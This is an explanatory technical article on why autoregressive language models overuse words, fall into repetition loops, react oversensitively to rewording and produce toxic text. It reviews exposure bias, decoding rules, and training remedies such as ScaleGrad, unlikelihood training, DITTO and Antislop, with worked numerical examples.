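# Repetition, oversensitivity and toxicity in autoregressive language models, and whether treating exposure bias helps

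## How language models are trained and how they write

An autoregressive language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. The model takes the text so far, called the prefix, and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A separate rule then picks one token to add to the end of the prefix, and the process repeats. Most language models in use today work this way, including those behind well-known chatbots.

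Autoregressive language models have four well-documented failures: they overuse certain words, get stuck repeating themselves, change their answers when a question is reworded without changing its meaning, and produce toxic language. One proposed cause of several of these failures is exposure bias, a gap between how a model is trained and how it is used. It learns by continuing text that people wrote, but when it writes, it has to continue its own text. Researchers have developed several training methods to close this gap, partly in the hope of reducing the failures too.

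### Predicting the next token

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a standard textbook, illustrates the cycle with the prefix "So long and thanks for". Its example model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, and other tokens smaller probabilities. If the rule picks "all", that token is added to the prefix and the model computes a new distribution, in which "the" has a probability of 0.77.

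Multiplying these numbers gives the probability of a longer stretch, so the model's probability for "all the" is 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. The same holds for a text of any length:

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

This is the chain rule of probability, which is exact, so processing a text from left to right loses no information.

Training turns the product into a quantity to minimise. Taking logarithms makes it a sum, and a minus sign makes it a loss:

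$$L=-\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log P(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

A token that the model gave a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.11 to the loss, and a token it gave 0.01 adds 4.6. The training program adjusts the model's weights, a little at a time, to reduce the total loss. The loss is lowest for the model that makes the training text most probable, so the method is called maximum likelihood. The loss depends only on the probability the model gave to the token that really came next, so it is the same whether the rest of the probability went to a good synonym or to nonsense.

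The prefix in that formula always comes from the training text. In this method, called teacher forcing, the program scores the prediction at one position and then moves to the next with the true token in place, whatever the model would have picked. Jurafsky and Martin compare it to a game devised by the mathematician Claude Shannon around 1950, in which a player guesses a hidden passage piece by piece, hears the right answer after each mistake, and carries on from the corrected text. Teacher forcing also makes training faster, because the whole passage is known in advance and a modern network can score every position at once. A model that had to continue its own text would first need to produce it token by token.

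The usual measure of how well a model predicts is perplexity, the inverse of the probability it assigns to a test text, adjusted for length:

$$\text{perplexity}=P(x_1,\dots,x_n)^{-1/n}$$

If a model gives the three tokens of a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, their product is 1/64 and the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. On average, the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better. Jurafsky and Martin caution that perplexity depends on how a model splits text into tokens, so comparisons between models with different tokenizers are unreliable.

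A second limitation matters more here: a perplexity test uses human-written prefixes throughout, as teacher forcing does. Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, point out that perplexity therefore captures the average error per step and misses any build-up of errors once a model continues from its own output. A good score shows that a model can predict the next token of someone else's text, but it is much weaker evidence about the 300th token of text the model generates itself.

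### Picking a token

A decoding rule picks each token from the model's probability distribution. This rule has a large effect on the generated text and contributes substantially to some of the failures that people attribute to models.

The table shows how an invented model with a vocabulary of five tokens might continue the prefix "She opened the". The second column gives the model's probability for each token, and the columns after it give the chance of each token being chosen under three decoding rules.

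| Token | Model's probability | Greedy choice | Temperature 0.5 | Nucleus sampling, 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| door | 0.40 | 1 | 0.561 | 0.471 |
| window | 0.30 | 0 | 0.316 | 0.353 |
| letter | 0.15 | 0 | 0.079 | 0.176 |
| box | 0.10 | 0 | 0.035 | 0 |
| river | 0.05 | 0 | 0.009 | 0 |

Greedy choice always takes the most likely token, so it writes "door" every time, but the resulting text is not always the most likely overall. Suppose the best token after "door" has a probability of 0.3 and the best token after "window" has 0.6. The greedy pair then has a probability of 0.40 × 0.3 = 0.12, while the pair beginning with "window" has 0.30 × 0.6 = 0.18. *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) describes this as a search error. The common remedy is beam search, which keeps the *k* most probable partial texts at each step instead of one.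 With *k* = 2, it would keep both "door" and "window" and find the better pair. The running time grows in proportion to *k*, and beam search can still miss the most likely text.

Searching for the most likely text makes sense when the input leaves little freedom in the output. *What Do You Get When You Cross Beam Search with Nucleus Sampling?* (2021) gives translation and question answering as examples, and contrasts them with creative tasks, which may benefit from some randomness. The obvious way to add randomness is to sample, drawing each token with exactly the probability the model gave it. In the example, sampling produces "She opened the river" one time in twenty.

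A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of such unlikely tokens. Even if together they hold only 1% of the probability at every step, a passage of 200 tokens has an 87% chance of containing at least one. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, call these tokens the "unreliable tail" and blame them for the incoherence of text produced by plain sampling.

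Temperature is one way to shrink the tail. The network first produces a raw score for each token, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Temperature sampling divides the scores by a number τ before that conversion:

$$P_\tau(x)=\frac{\exp(u_x/\tau)}{\sum_{v}\exp(u_v/\tau)}$$

Here *u* is the raw score. A temperature of 1 changes nothing. A temperature of 0.5 is equivalent to squaring each probability and rescaling the results to add up to 1. The squares in the example are 0.16, 0.09, 0.0225, 0.01 and 0.0025, which sum to 0.285, so "door" gets a probability of 0.16 divided by 0.285, or 0.561. As the temperature falls towards zero, sampling approaches greedy choice. A temperature above 1 flattens the distribution and makes unlikely tokens more likely.

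Two other rules exclude unlikely tokens entirely. Top-*k* sampling keeps the *k* most likely tokens and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. Choosing *k* is difficult because the number of plausible tokens varies. A small *k* discards most of the dozens of nouns that could follow "She opened the", while a large *k* allows implausible tokens after "Once upon a", where almost nothing but "time" fits. Nucleus sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues proposed, adjusts the number of tokens by keeping the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least a threshold *p*. With a threshold of 0.8, "door" and "window" reach only 0.70, so "letter" is also kept, which brings the total to 0.85. Dividing the three probabilities by 0.85 gives the last column of the table. Nucleus sampling raised the probability of "letter" from 0.15 to 0.176 because it preserves the proportions among the tokens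 it keeps. Temperature nearly halved the original probability of "letter" but still allowed "river", which nucleus sampling excluded.

Holtzman and colleagues compared these rules on GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model from 2019 with 762 million parameters. They generated 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens from the openings of web documents, then measured the perplexity of each kind of text under the same model. Lower perplexity means more predictable text. Human continuations had a perplexity of 12.38. Greedy text was far more predictable, at 1.50, and about 74% of the greedy passages ended in a repeating phrase. Plain sampling produced text that was less predictable than the human continuations, at 22.73. Nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.95 was close to the human figure, at 13.13.

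GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, so the exact numbers are dated. The gap between human text and the most probable text is the more interesting finding. The team conjectures that people avoid stating the obvious, so good writing repeatedly uses less probable words. If so, a decoding rule that maximises probability has the wrong objective, however good the model gets.

*Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) gives a theoretical reason why cutting the tail works so well. It proves that discarding every token below some probability threshold can guarantee that each remaining token has a nonzero probability in the true distribution, which the model only approximates.

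### Exposure bias

Suppose the training text contains the sentence "She opened the window and climbed out". The example below compares one step of training on it with one step of writing, using the same invented model.

| | Training step | Generation step |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix | "She opened the", copied from the training text | "She opened the", which the model wrote |
| Prediction | door 0.40, window 0.30, and so on | door 0.40, window 0.30, and so on |
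| What happens next | The program looks up the true token, "window", and adds −log 0.30, about 1.20, to the loss | The decoding rule picks a token, say "door" |
| Following prefix | "She opened the window" | "She opened the door" |

Training and generation differ only in the last row. In training, the model's prediction of "door" affects the loss and is then discarded, while in generation "door" becomes part of the text that the model must continue. Ranzato and colleagues coined the term "exposure bias" for this mismatch between prefixes from data and prefixes from the model.

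A model will have been trained on thousands of sentences like "She opened the door", but hardly any human text begins "She opened the river". If the model picks "river", its training has done little to settle what it should predict next. Arora and colleagues describe how errors could then accumulate, with an unfamiliar prefix leading to another poor token that makes the prefix stranger still. Researchers disagree about how much this happens in practice. The decoding rule also matters because it determines which prefixes the model continues; greedy decoding, for example, would never have chosen "river" here.

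In pretraining, the stage described so far, a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. Jurafsky and Martin list three later stages for current models. Instruction tuning trains the model on example requests and responses. Preference training steers it towards responses that people or other models rated higher. Reinforcement learning rewards answers that a program can check, for instance in mathematics.

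Instruction tuning normally keeps teacher forcing. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) argues that the model therefore still gets no practice at recovering from its mistakes, because the correct text replaces each wrong prediction in the prefix. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the model has to write an answer before it can be rewarded.

Some developers now add a stage to address the mismatch between training and inference. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), Meta's report on a model for consumer hardware, describes on-policy distillation between instruction tuning and reinforcement learning. The small model writes text, and a larger one supplies the target probabilities at each token. According to the report, this "resolves the train–inference distribution shift". The evidence for this is indirect. Reinforcement learning gave consistently better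 results after the extra stage than without it, which is a good reason to keep the stage but does not measure exposure bias.

### The four failures

A word or phrase is over-represented when it appears more often across a model's outputs than in comparable human text. For example, thirty out of a hundred short stories from one model might have a heroine called Elara. Each story may read well on its own, so the problem is visible only when someone counts how often the name appears across all of them.

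Repetition happens inside a single output. Holtzman and colleagues gave GPT-2 the opening of a news story about unicorns in the Andes and decoded with beam search. The continuation named the Universidad Nacional Autónoma de México as the researchers' institution, then repeated the name until the output ended. A repetition loop is a stretch of repetition like this, which the model does not leave. It is easy to confuse with over-representation, but either can occur without the other. A model can use a favourite adjective in every essay without ever looping, and GPT-2 looped on the university's name although it is not a phrase the model generally overuses.

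A language model is oversensitive if its output changes a lot when its input changes but keeps the same meaning. For example, an oversensitive model might answer "Canberra" to "What is the capital of Australia?" and "Sydney" to "Which city is Australia's capital?" At least one of these answers must be wrong, but a model can also be oversensitive when both of its answers are acceptable.

Toxicity covers language that readers would find rude, hateful or abusive. Researchers usually measure it with a classifier that gives each text a score from 0 to 1. Jurafsky and Martin cite work showing that even entirely harmless prompts can lead models to produce hate speech. For example, a model might complete "My new neighbours come from" with an insult about a nationality.

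Repetition, oversensitivity and toxicity have separate histories and do not obviously belong together. In *Dynamic Scheduled Sampling with Imitation Loss for Neural Text Generation*, Lin, Jwalapuram and Joty (2023) noted that frequent tokens dominate generated text. They treated all three problems as failures of robustness and tested whether reducing exposure bias would lessen them. They reasoned that a model that behaves the same on its own tokens as on human ones should also cope better with other prefixes unlike those in its training. Earlier work on exposure bias had mostly looked at scores on particular tasks, such as translation.

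This hypothesis seems to fit repetition best, because a model in a loop is predicting from its own repeated text. In oversensitivity, the reworded question comes from a user, so exposure bias in the strict sense can arise only once the model starts to answer. Any link would have to depend on how well the model handles unfamiliar prefixes in general. The link to toxicity is even less certain, because web text contains plenty of abuse, and a model that continues a hostile passage in a hostile tone may be predicting its training data quite accurately.

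## Words and phrases that models use too often

The simplest measure of over-representation divides a word's frequency in a model's text by its frequency in comparable human text:

$$\rho(w)=\frac{f_{\text{model}}(w)}{f_{\text{human}}(w)}$$

The table applies this to invented figures for short stories, in occurrences per million words.

| Word | People | Model | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
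| said | 4,000 | 5,200 | 1.3 | 1,200 |
| whisper | 50 | 400 | 8 | 350 |
| tapestry | 4 | 120 | 30 | 116 |
| Elara | 0.01 | 300 | 30,000 | about 300 |

"Said" has the largest difference and the smallest ratio. Ratios highlight rare words and differences highlight common ones, so using only one measure would miss some cases. Ratios for very rare words are also unstable. In a human corpus of 100 million words, a rate of 0.01 per million means one occurrence of "Elara", and a second would halve the ratio.

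The most striking published figures have this weakness. In *Antislop* (2025), Paech, Roush and colleagues had Google's open model Gemma 3 12B respond to 2,000 creative writing prompts. The name "Elara" was 85,513 times as frequent in the model's responses as in human text, largely because people hardly ever use it. The phrase "voice trembling slightly" was 731 times as frequent. Some models used the construction "It's not X, it's Y" only 6.3 times as often as people do.

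Overuse also appears in text that people publish with a chatbot's help. In *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2024) extended the 2021–22 trend for each word in biomedical abstracts and compared it with usage in 2024. "Delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as expected from the trend. "Potential", already a common word, appeared in an extra 4.5% of all abstracts. Earlier surges involved words tied to events, such as "zika" and "pandemic", but nearly all the new excess words were style words. In the journal version, *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (2025), the team concluded that language models had processed at least 13.5% of abstracts from 2024.

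Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, tightened that minimum. Suppose a share *q* of abstracts contains a word, and the old trend predicts a share *p*. Even if every abstract written with a model's help contained the word, the share of such abstracts would have to be at least

$$\frac{q-p}{1-p}$$

"These" appeared in 50% of abstracts in December 2025, against a predicted 33%, which gives an estimate of about 25% (0.17 / 0.67). Combining many such words raised the estimate to 68% of abstracts and 89% of full papers. These estimates could be wrong because the predicted share doesn't account for people who may have picked up these words from chatbots or started to avoid them.

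### Frequent words in early models

In 2019, researchers worried about common words rather than unusual ones. A rank-frequency curve orders all the words in a vocabulary from most to least common and plots how often each occurs. In human text, the frequency of the word at rank *r* is roughly proportional to $1/r^s$, a pattern known as Zipf's law. If *s* is 1, the hundredth most common word occurs a hundredth as often as the most common one. A higher *s* makes the curve steeper, and common words then make up more of the text.

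With GPT-2 Large, Holtzman and colleagues estimated the exponent *s* at 0.93 for human text and 1.00 for greedy text. Plain sampling also gave 0.93, and its curve was the closest to the human one, with a slight excess of rare words. Most of the excess of common words therefore seems to have come from the decoding rule. But the exponent alone can mislead, since beam search scored 0.94, almost the human figure, while its full curve was clearly different.

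Counting distinct tokens is simpler still, provided the texts are equally long. In *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) trained a model on Wikipedia articles and recorded its most likely next token at every position in articles it had not seen. The predictions contained 11,600 distinct tokens, compared with 18,900 in the articles. Every prefix in this test was human text, so exposure bias cannot have caused the shortfall. They blamed the maximum likelihood objective and proposed unlikelihood training, which adds a penalty for tokens the model should avoid.

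Even a perfect model would show part of the shortfall, because always taking the most likely token discards all the others. Suppose people complete "The soup was" with "hot" 45% of the time, "warm" 40% and "scalding" 15%, and a model gives these words probabilities of 0.48, 0.39 and 0.13. Plain sampling overuses "hot" by three percentage points. A temperature of 0.5 raises its share to 58%. Nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.8 raises it to 55% and never produces "scalding". Greedy decoding produces "hot" every time, and would do so even if the model's probabilities matched the human ones. A small bias in the model can therefore become a large one in its text, particularly in contexts that come up often.

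To find out how biased the probabilities themselves are, one would need to know the true probability of each sentence, which nobody does for English. LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, got around this by making an artificial language. They trained a GPT-2 model on 1.5 million sentences from the web and treated its output as the language to learn, since they could compute the exact probability of anything it wrote. They then trained new models on a million sentences of that output and tested them on 500,000 fresh ones. For each sentence *x*, the error was

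$$\text{error}(x)=\log p_{\text{new model}}(x)-\log p_{\text{language}}(x)$$

A negative error means the new model gave the sentence too little probability. Most errors were negative, and they were larger for rarer sentences. Training on 30 million sentences reduced the error at first, but the improvement then levelled off.

The model gave too much probability to sentences that the researchers had damaged by repeatedly swapping, deleting, inserting or replacing tokens at random. The experiment found no sign that the missing probability had gone to common sentences, which would have explained bland text. The excess on damaged sentences is consistent with plain sampling sometimes picking continuations that make no sense. Cutting off unlikely tokens removes many of those continuations, but it also removes legitimate rare words that the model already undervalues. LeBrun and colleagues note that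 their artificial language probably has less structure than a real one, so the size of the error may not carry over to English.

### Preference training

A drift towards frequent tokens does not explain the words that people now associate with chatbots, such as "delve", "intricate" and "nuanced". These words are uncommon in human writing, so the drift should make them rarer. According to *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026), an earlier study by Tom Juzek and Zina Ward found no evidence that the models' architecture, decoding or raw training data was responsible, which left preference training as a possible cause.

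Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, tested this with two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 3B. Llama Base has only been through pretraining, while Llama Instruct has also had instruction tuning and preference training. The preference stage uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which takes pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more probable relative to the other. Juzek and Ward gave both models the first halves of 9,853 biomedical abstracts from 2020 and had them write the rest, which produced over two million words from each. They then compared how often each word occurred, in occurrences per million:

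| Word | Llama Base | Llama Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| nuanced | 0.6 | 51.4 |
| underscore (verb) | 4.3 | 124.9 |
| firstly | 2.4 | 119.2 |
| radar | 0.6 | 16.4 |

Llama Instruct used 814 words significantly more often than Llama Base did, and it used 813 of those significantly more often than the human-written second halves of the abstracts did. The exact ratios are less reliable, because 0.6 per million is only one or two occurrences in a corpus this size. "Radar" is on the list because a few abstracts were about radar and Llama Instruct stayed on topic.

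The second part of the study tested whether people like these words. Llama Instruct used keywords to write hundreds of versions of each of 50 abstracts. Juzek and Ward scored each version by the words it contained, giving more weight to words whose use had risen more between the two models. They discarded versions with notorious words such as "delve", then chose 30 pairs, each with a high-scoring version and a low-scoring one of similar length. The raters were 400 people from countries in the Global South, where companies often hire workers for preference training. After the researchers excluded careless raters, 4,039 judgements remained, and 52.4% favoured the version with more of the suspect words.

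The 52.4% preference is significant (p < 0.01) by a test that treats every judgement as independent. But the judgements were not independent, because each rater judged up to 20 pairs and each pair had more than 100 judgements. Juzek and Ward also fitted a regression that allows for differences between raters and between pairs. They report a highly significant result, but it compares the preference with 0% rather than with the 50% expected by chance. The regression's figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so 52.4% is only 1.5 standard errors above chance and could easily be luck.

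If the preference is real, training could magnify it. In the idealised mathematics of DPO, a preference of 52.4% corresponds to a difference in reward of log(0.524 / 0.476), or about 0.096. Training then multiplies the relative probability of the two texts by

$$\exp\left(\frac{0.096}{\beta}\right)$$

where β controls how strongly the method holds the model to its starting point. The factor is about 2.6 when β is 0.1, a common setting, and about 120 when β is 0.02. So a preference too slight for any one rater to notice might still change a model's vocabulary. The difficulty is that raters chose the high-scoring version only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", the word with the largest increase. Perhaps they had already learned to associate it with chatbots.

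The comparison between the two Llama models also cannot separate the effects of preference training from those of instruction tuning. Juzek and Ward considered instruction tuning an unlikely cause, but later work makes it harder to dismiss. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) tracked the branching factor, roughly the number of continuations a model treats as plausible at each step, through the training of OLMo 2, a family of open models. In story writing, instruction tuning reduced the branching factor of the 7-billion-parameter model by 42.3%, and DPO reduced it by 20.5%. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the reductions were 14.9% from instruction tuning and 25.6% from DPO. Both stages clearly change how varied a model's writing is, although a narrower range of continuations is not the same as overusing words like "nuanced".

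Instruction tuning could also pass habits from one model to another. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), the instruction data for one version of Olmo 3 came partly from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. A model trained on such text may overuse the same words even if no human rater preferred them.

Preference training does not always produce overuse either. *Not X, but When* (2026) counted the Mandarin equivalent of "not X but Y" in answers to 1,061 prompts. Commercial models used it between 2.38 and 8.68 times per 10,000 characters, compared with 0.942 in human text. Twelve open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, from different stages of training and some of them trained with DPO, ranged from 0 to 1.41, and ten were below 0.5. These open training recipes did not reproduce whatever makes the construction so common in commercial models.

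Although it is uncertain which later stage is to blame, exposure bias does not explain why Llama Instruct used "nuanced" more than 80 times as often as Llama Base. Both models had the same kind of pretraining, and both have to continue their own text when they write. Preference training also commonly uses answers that a model wrote, which should make training more like use. Overuse that appears at this stage needs another explanation, such as what raters reward or what the training examples contain. Exposure bias might still add to the problem once an overused word is in the prefix, but Juzek and Ward's experiment does not test that.

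### Similar answers from different models

Models can overuse ideas as well as words. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 answers per request from each model. They used a temperature of 1 and nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.9, so the answers could vary widely. They then used a separate program to turn each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how similar the embeddings were. A similarity of 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction.

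When one model answered the same request several times, the average similarity between its answers exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were nearly as close, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two versions of Alibaba's Qwen, which may well have shared training data, both produced "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself". DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different companies, both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" in descriptions of phone cases.

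A similarity threshold of 0.8 is hard to interpret without knowing how often different answers to the same request exceed it. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) found that 20% to 32% of pairs expressing different ideas did, since such answers share a topic and a format. The original pairs exceeded the threshold two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains.

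In the best-known example from *Artificial Hivemind*, most models asked for a metaphor about time answer that time is a river. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the request with 15 newer models, and 80.5% of the 750 answers mentioned a river. They also tried eleven other topics and found that answers about time were among the least varied, so this example exaggerates the general pattern. Neither study includes human answers to the same requests, and plenty of people might also choose a river, since the comparison is an old cliché.

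The two teams also disagree about remedies. Jiang and colleagues found that a sampling rule designed for diversity left most answers similar, and argued that developers should address the problem in training as well. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the less common metaphors already appear in the models' answers, and they increased variety just by changing the prompt.

### Changing the training signal or the output

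ScaleGrad, a method that Lin, Han and Joty (2021), in *Straight to the Gradient*, introduced, tackles the narrow vocabulary of early models. At each position in a training text, it divides the vocabulary into tokens that have already appeared in that text and tokens that have not. It multiplies the probability of every unused token by a number γ between 0 and 1, then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1:

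$$\tilde p_i=\begin{cases}\gamma p_i/Z & \text{if token } i \text{ is unused}\\ p_i/Z & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here *Z* is the total before rescaling. The loss uses these adjusted probabilities in place of the model's own. Because the adjustment makes unused tokens look less likely, the model must raise their real probability further to achieve a low loss.

Suppose the true next token is "flooded", which has not appeared yet. The model gives it a probability of 0.4, gives the already used "river" 0.3, and spreads the remaining 0.3 over other unused tokens. With γ at 0.2, *Z* is 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.3 = 0.44. The adjusted probability of "flooded" is 0.08 / 0.44, or about 0.18, and that of "river" is 0.3 / 0.44, or about 0.68. In ordinary training, the gradient pushes the true token's raw score up by one minus its probability and pushes every other token's score down by its probability. ScaleGrad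 uses the adjusted probabilities instead, so the upward push on "flooded" grows from 0.6 to 0.82, and the downward push on "river" grows from 0.3 to 0.68. If "river" had been the true token, training would still have pushed its score up, but by less.

Lin and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia text using ScaleGrad, with γ set to 0.2, and had it continue passages by greedy decoding. Its continuations contained 22,250 distinct words, compared with 16,830 after ordinary training and 27,550 in human text. Two raters compared continuations of 100 passages and preferred ScaleGrad's 84% of the time. But perplexity rose from 13.24 to 14.20, so the model became slightly worse at predicting human text. Unlikelihood training raised perplexity further, to 16.06, and produced only 19,110 distinct words.

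ScaleGrad keeps teacher forcing, so this improvement did not require training the model on text it had generated. However, the method treats any token that has not appeared in the current text as unused, so it would not discourage a model from naming one character Elara in every story.

Antislop targets that habit. It first compares a model's stories with human writing, as described above, and lists the most overused words and phrases. When a listed phrase appears as the model writes, a sampler goes back to the phrase's first token, lowers that token's probability and picks again. This avoids blocking other words, which banning tokens outright can do. For example, if a tokenizer splits "catatonic" into "cat" and "atonic", banning "cat" also blocks every other word that starts with that token.

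The reduction depends on a setting *s* between 0 and 1:

$$p_{\text{new}}=p_{\text{old}}\times 10^{-10s}$$

Paech and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for an essay on tapestry weaving when "tapestry" is on the list. The model assigns the word a probability of 0.99, and the next best token, "mural", has 0.0005. With *s* at 0.2, the sampler cuts the 0.99 to 0.0099. It then discards any token less than a tenth as probable as the leading one. "Mural" is now about a twentieth as probable as "tapestry", so it is discarded and the model still writes "tapestry". In an ordinary story, where there are good alternatives, the same setting would usually lead to another word.

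The sampler can remove every listed pattern, but going back so often is expensive. Generation speed fell by 69% with a list of 1,000 patterns and by 96% with 8,000. The last step avoids this cost by training the model itself. Each time the sampler goes back, it records the text so far, the rejected token and several acceptable alternatives, such as "Nadia" and "Freya" in place of "Elara". Training then raises the scores of the alternatives until they exceed that of the rejected token by a set margin. At that point the push stops. Penalties keep the scores of all other tokens close to their original values. The team calls this final token preference optimization (FTPO), and compared it with DPO on the same examples:

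| Gemma 3 12B | Reduction in listed patterns | Writing quality, out of 100 | Vocabulary diversity (original = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 67.8 | 100 |
| FTPO, 2,000 patterns | 92% | 68.9 | 101 |
| FTPO, 8,000 patterns | 83% | 67.5 | 95 |
| DPO, 2,000 patterns | 82% | 63.0 | 91 |
| DPO, 8,000 patterns | 81% | 54.6 | 74 |

FTPO also had drawbacks. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 59.0% to 55.9% with 2,000 patterns but did not fall with 8,000. Llama 3.3 70B deteriorated more easily under this kind of training, so the team changed only its final layer and achieved a 66% reduction. The writing scores come from another language model, GPT-5, rather than human readers.

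The reduction also applies only to patterns on the list. If most of the princesses once called Elara are now called Nadia, the model has swapped one overused name for another. Repeating the comparison with human text after training would reveal such a swap.

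## Why repeated text sustains itself

Measuring repetition takes only counting. An n-gram is a run of *n* consecutive tokens, and the n-gram repetition ratio is the share of n-grams that duplicate an earlier one:

$$\text{rep-}n=1-\frac{\text{number of distinct }n\text{-grams}}{\text{number of all }n\text{-grams}}$$

If each word counts as a token, "the rain fell and the rain fell and the rain fell" has 11 tokens and therefore 8 four-grams. The last four duplicate the first four, so rep-4 is 1 − 4/8, or 0.5. A 100-token text that only cycled through the same four tokens would score 1 − 4/97, or 0.96.

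Welleck and colleagues call this ratio seq-rep-4 when they average it over a model's continuations. When their Wikipedia-trained model continued 50-token openings for 100 tokens by greedy decoding, it scored 0.442, compared with 0.006 for human text.

The ratio does not distinguish a loop from an article that repeats a long official name for good reason. *FOCUS & RePAIR* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter measure, counting a text as looping if a single phrase makes up at least 30% of it.

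### Getting into a loop and staying there

A model has to enter a loop before it can get stuck in one, and the two steps may have different causes. Lee and colleagues write *R* for the probability that a text enters a loop, and ρ for the highest probability, at any one token, of staying in it. The probability of a loop that lasts another ℓ tokens is then at most

$$R\times\rho^{\ell}$$

Strictly, this holds only if a text enters the loop at most once, since a text could leave and re-enter it. A loop has a 61% chance of lasting 50 more tokens when ρ is 0.99, but an 8% chance when ρ is 0.95. Halving *R* only halves the number of long loops, so a small change in ρ can have a much larger effect.

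In a real model, the probability of staying in a loop rises as the loop goes on. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Learning to Break the Loop* with a 750-million-parameter model they had trained on Wikipedia articles. They fed it one sentence repeated up to 100 times and recorded the probability of every token in every copy. If the sentence is "I love oranges", the test compares the probability of "oranges" after "I love" with its probability after "I love oranges. I love".

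One earlier copy of a sentence raised the probability of more than 90% of tokens when the sentence was repeated. Further copies almost always raised it again, until it levelled off. This self-reinforcement occurred with sentences from books and Wikipedia, and even with strings of random tokens. The probability rose faster and levelled off higher for sentences that were more probable to begin with. Greedy decoding tends to produce such sentences, which helps to explain why it loops so often.

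People rarely write the same sentence twice in a row. Only 0.02% of sentences in the Wikipedia data repeat the one before, so the model is unlikely to have learned loops by imitating them. Xu and colleagues suggest that it learned the shortcut of finding an earlier passage that matches the current words and copying whatever came next. This works well for names and set phrases but badly for whole sentences.

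Self-reinforcement can also defeat nucleus sampling. If *a* is the total probability of tokens that continue the loop and *e* the total probability of tokens that leave it, counting only tokens that survive the cut, the chance of staying is

$$\rho=\frac{a}{a+e}$$

Suppose the looping token has a probability of 0.85 and the next best token has 0.08. With a threshold of 0.9, nucleus sampling keeps both, and the chance of staying in the loop is 0.85 / 0.93, or about 0.91. After a few more repetitions, the looping token's probability may reach 0.92. The token then passes the threshold alone, so sampling always picks it and the text cannot leave the loop at that point in the phrase.

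Xu and colleagues designed a training method, DITTO, to reverse the rise. The program takes a sentence from the training data, repeats it until it fills the model's input, and applies the loss

$$L=-\log\left(1-\left|p_n-\lambda\,p_{n-1}\right|\right)$$

where $p_n$ is the probability of a token in the *n*th copy and $p_{n-1}$ is its probability in the copy before. With λ at 0.5, the loss is lowest when each copy is half as probable as the last. If a token had a probability of 0.6 in the previous copy, the target is 0.3. A model that gives it 0.8 incurs a loss of 0.69. Half of the training updates use this loss and half use ordinary text, so that the model does not forget how to copy where copying is right.

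Training with DITTO cut the share of duplicate sentences in greedy text from 14.5% to 2.9% and rep-4 from 44.2% to 22.0%. Perplexity improved slightly, from 25.68 to 24.33. The probability of a repeated sentence dropped with each copy, whereas it still rose in models trained with unlikelihood training or ScaleGrad. But when Li, Lan and colleagues (2023) retested DITTO on GPT-2 in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, rep-4 fell only from 32.6% to 28.3%. They used a different model and shorter prompts, so the results are not directly comparable, but the smaller drop makes the size of DITTO's benefit less certain.

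### The training objective

Language models favour repeated words even before a loop begins. Welleck and colleagues recorded their model's most likely next word at every position in human-written articles. That word had already appeared among the previous 128 words in 62% of cases, compared with 49% for the actual next word. Part of this gap again comes from always taking the most likely word, which is often a common word such as "the" or "of" that has usually appeared already.

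One explanation is that maximum likelihood training causes repetition, for two reasons. It optimizes the entire next-token distribution, although greedy decoding and beam search depend only on the top few tokens. It also relies on teacher forcing, so nothing corrects errors that build up over a longer text.

Unlikelihood training addresses the first problem by adding a penalty to the usual loss at each position:

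$$L_t=-\log p(x_t\mid x_{<t})\;-\;\alpha\sum_{c\in C_t}\log\bigl(1-p(c\mid x_{<t})\bigr)$$

The set $C_t$ contains every token that has already appeared in the text, except the true next token, and α sets the strength of the penalty. When α is 1, a token in $C_t$ adds 0.69 to the loss if its probability is 0.5, and 0.05 if its probability is 0.05.

For the second problem, they had the model continue human-written openings by greedy decoding, then penalised each token that belonged to a repeated four-gram. This took only 1,500 updates. The table gives seq-rep-4 after each kind of training:

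| Training | Greedy decoding | Beam search |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 0.442 | 0.523 |
| Penalty on human text | 0.283 | 0.336 |
| Penalty on the model's own text | 0.137 | 0.019 |
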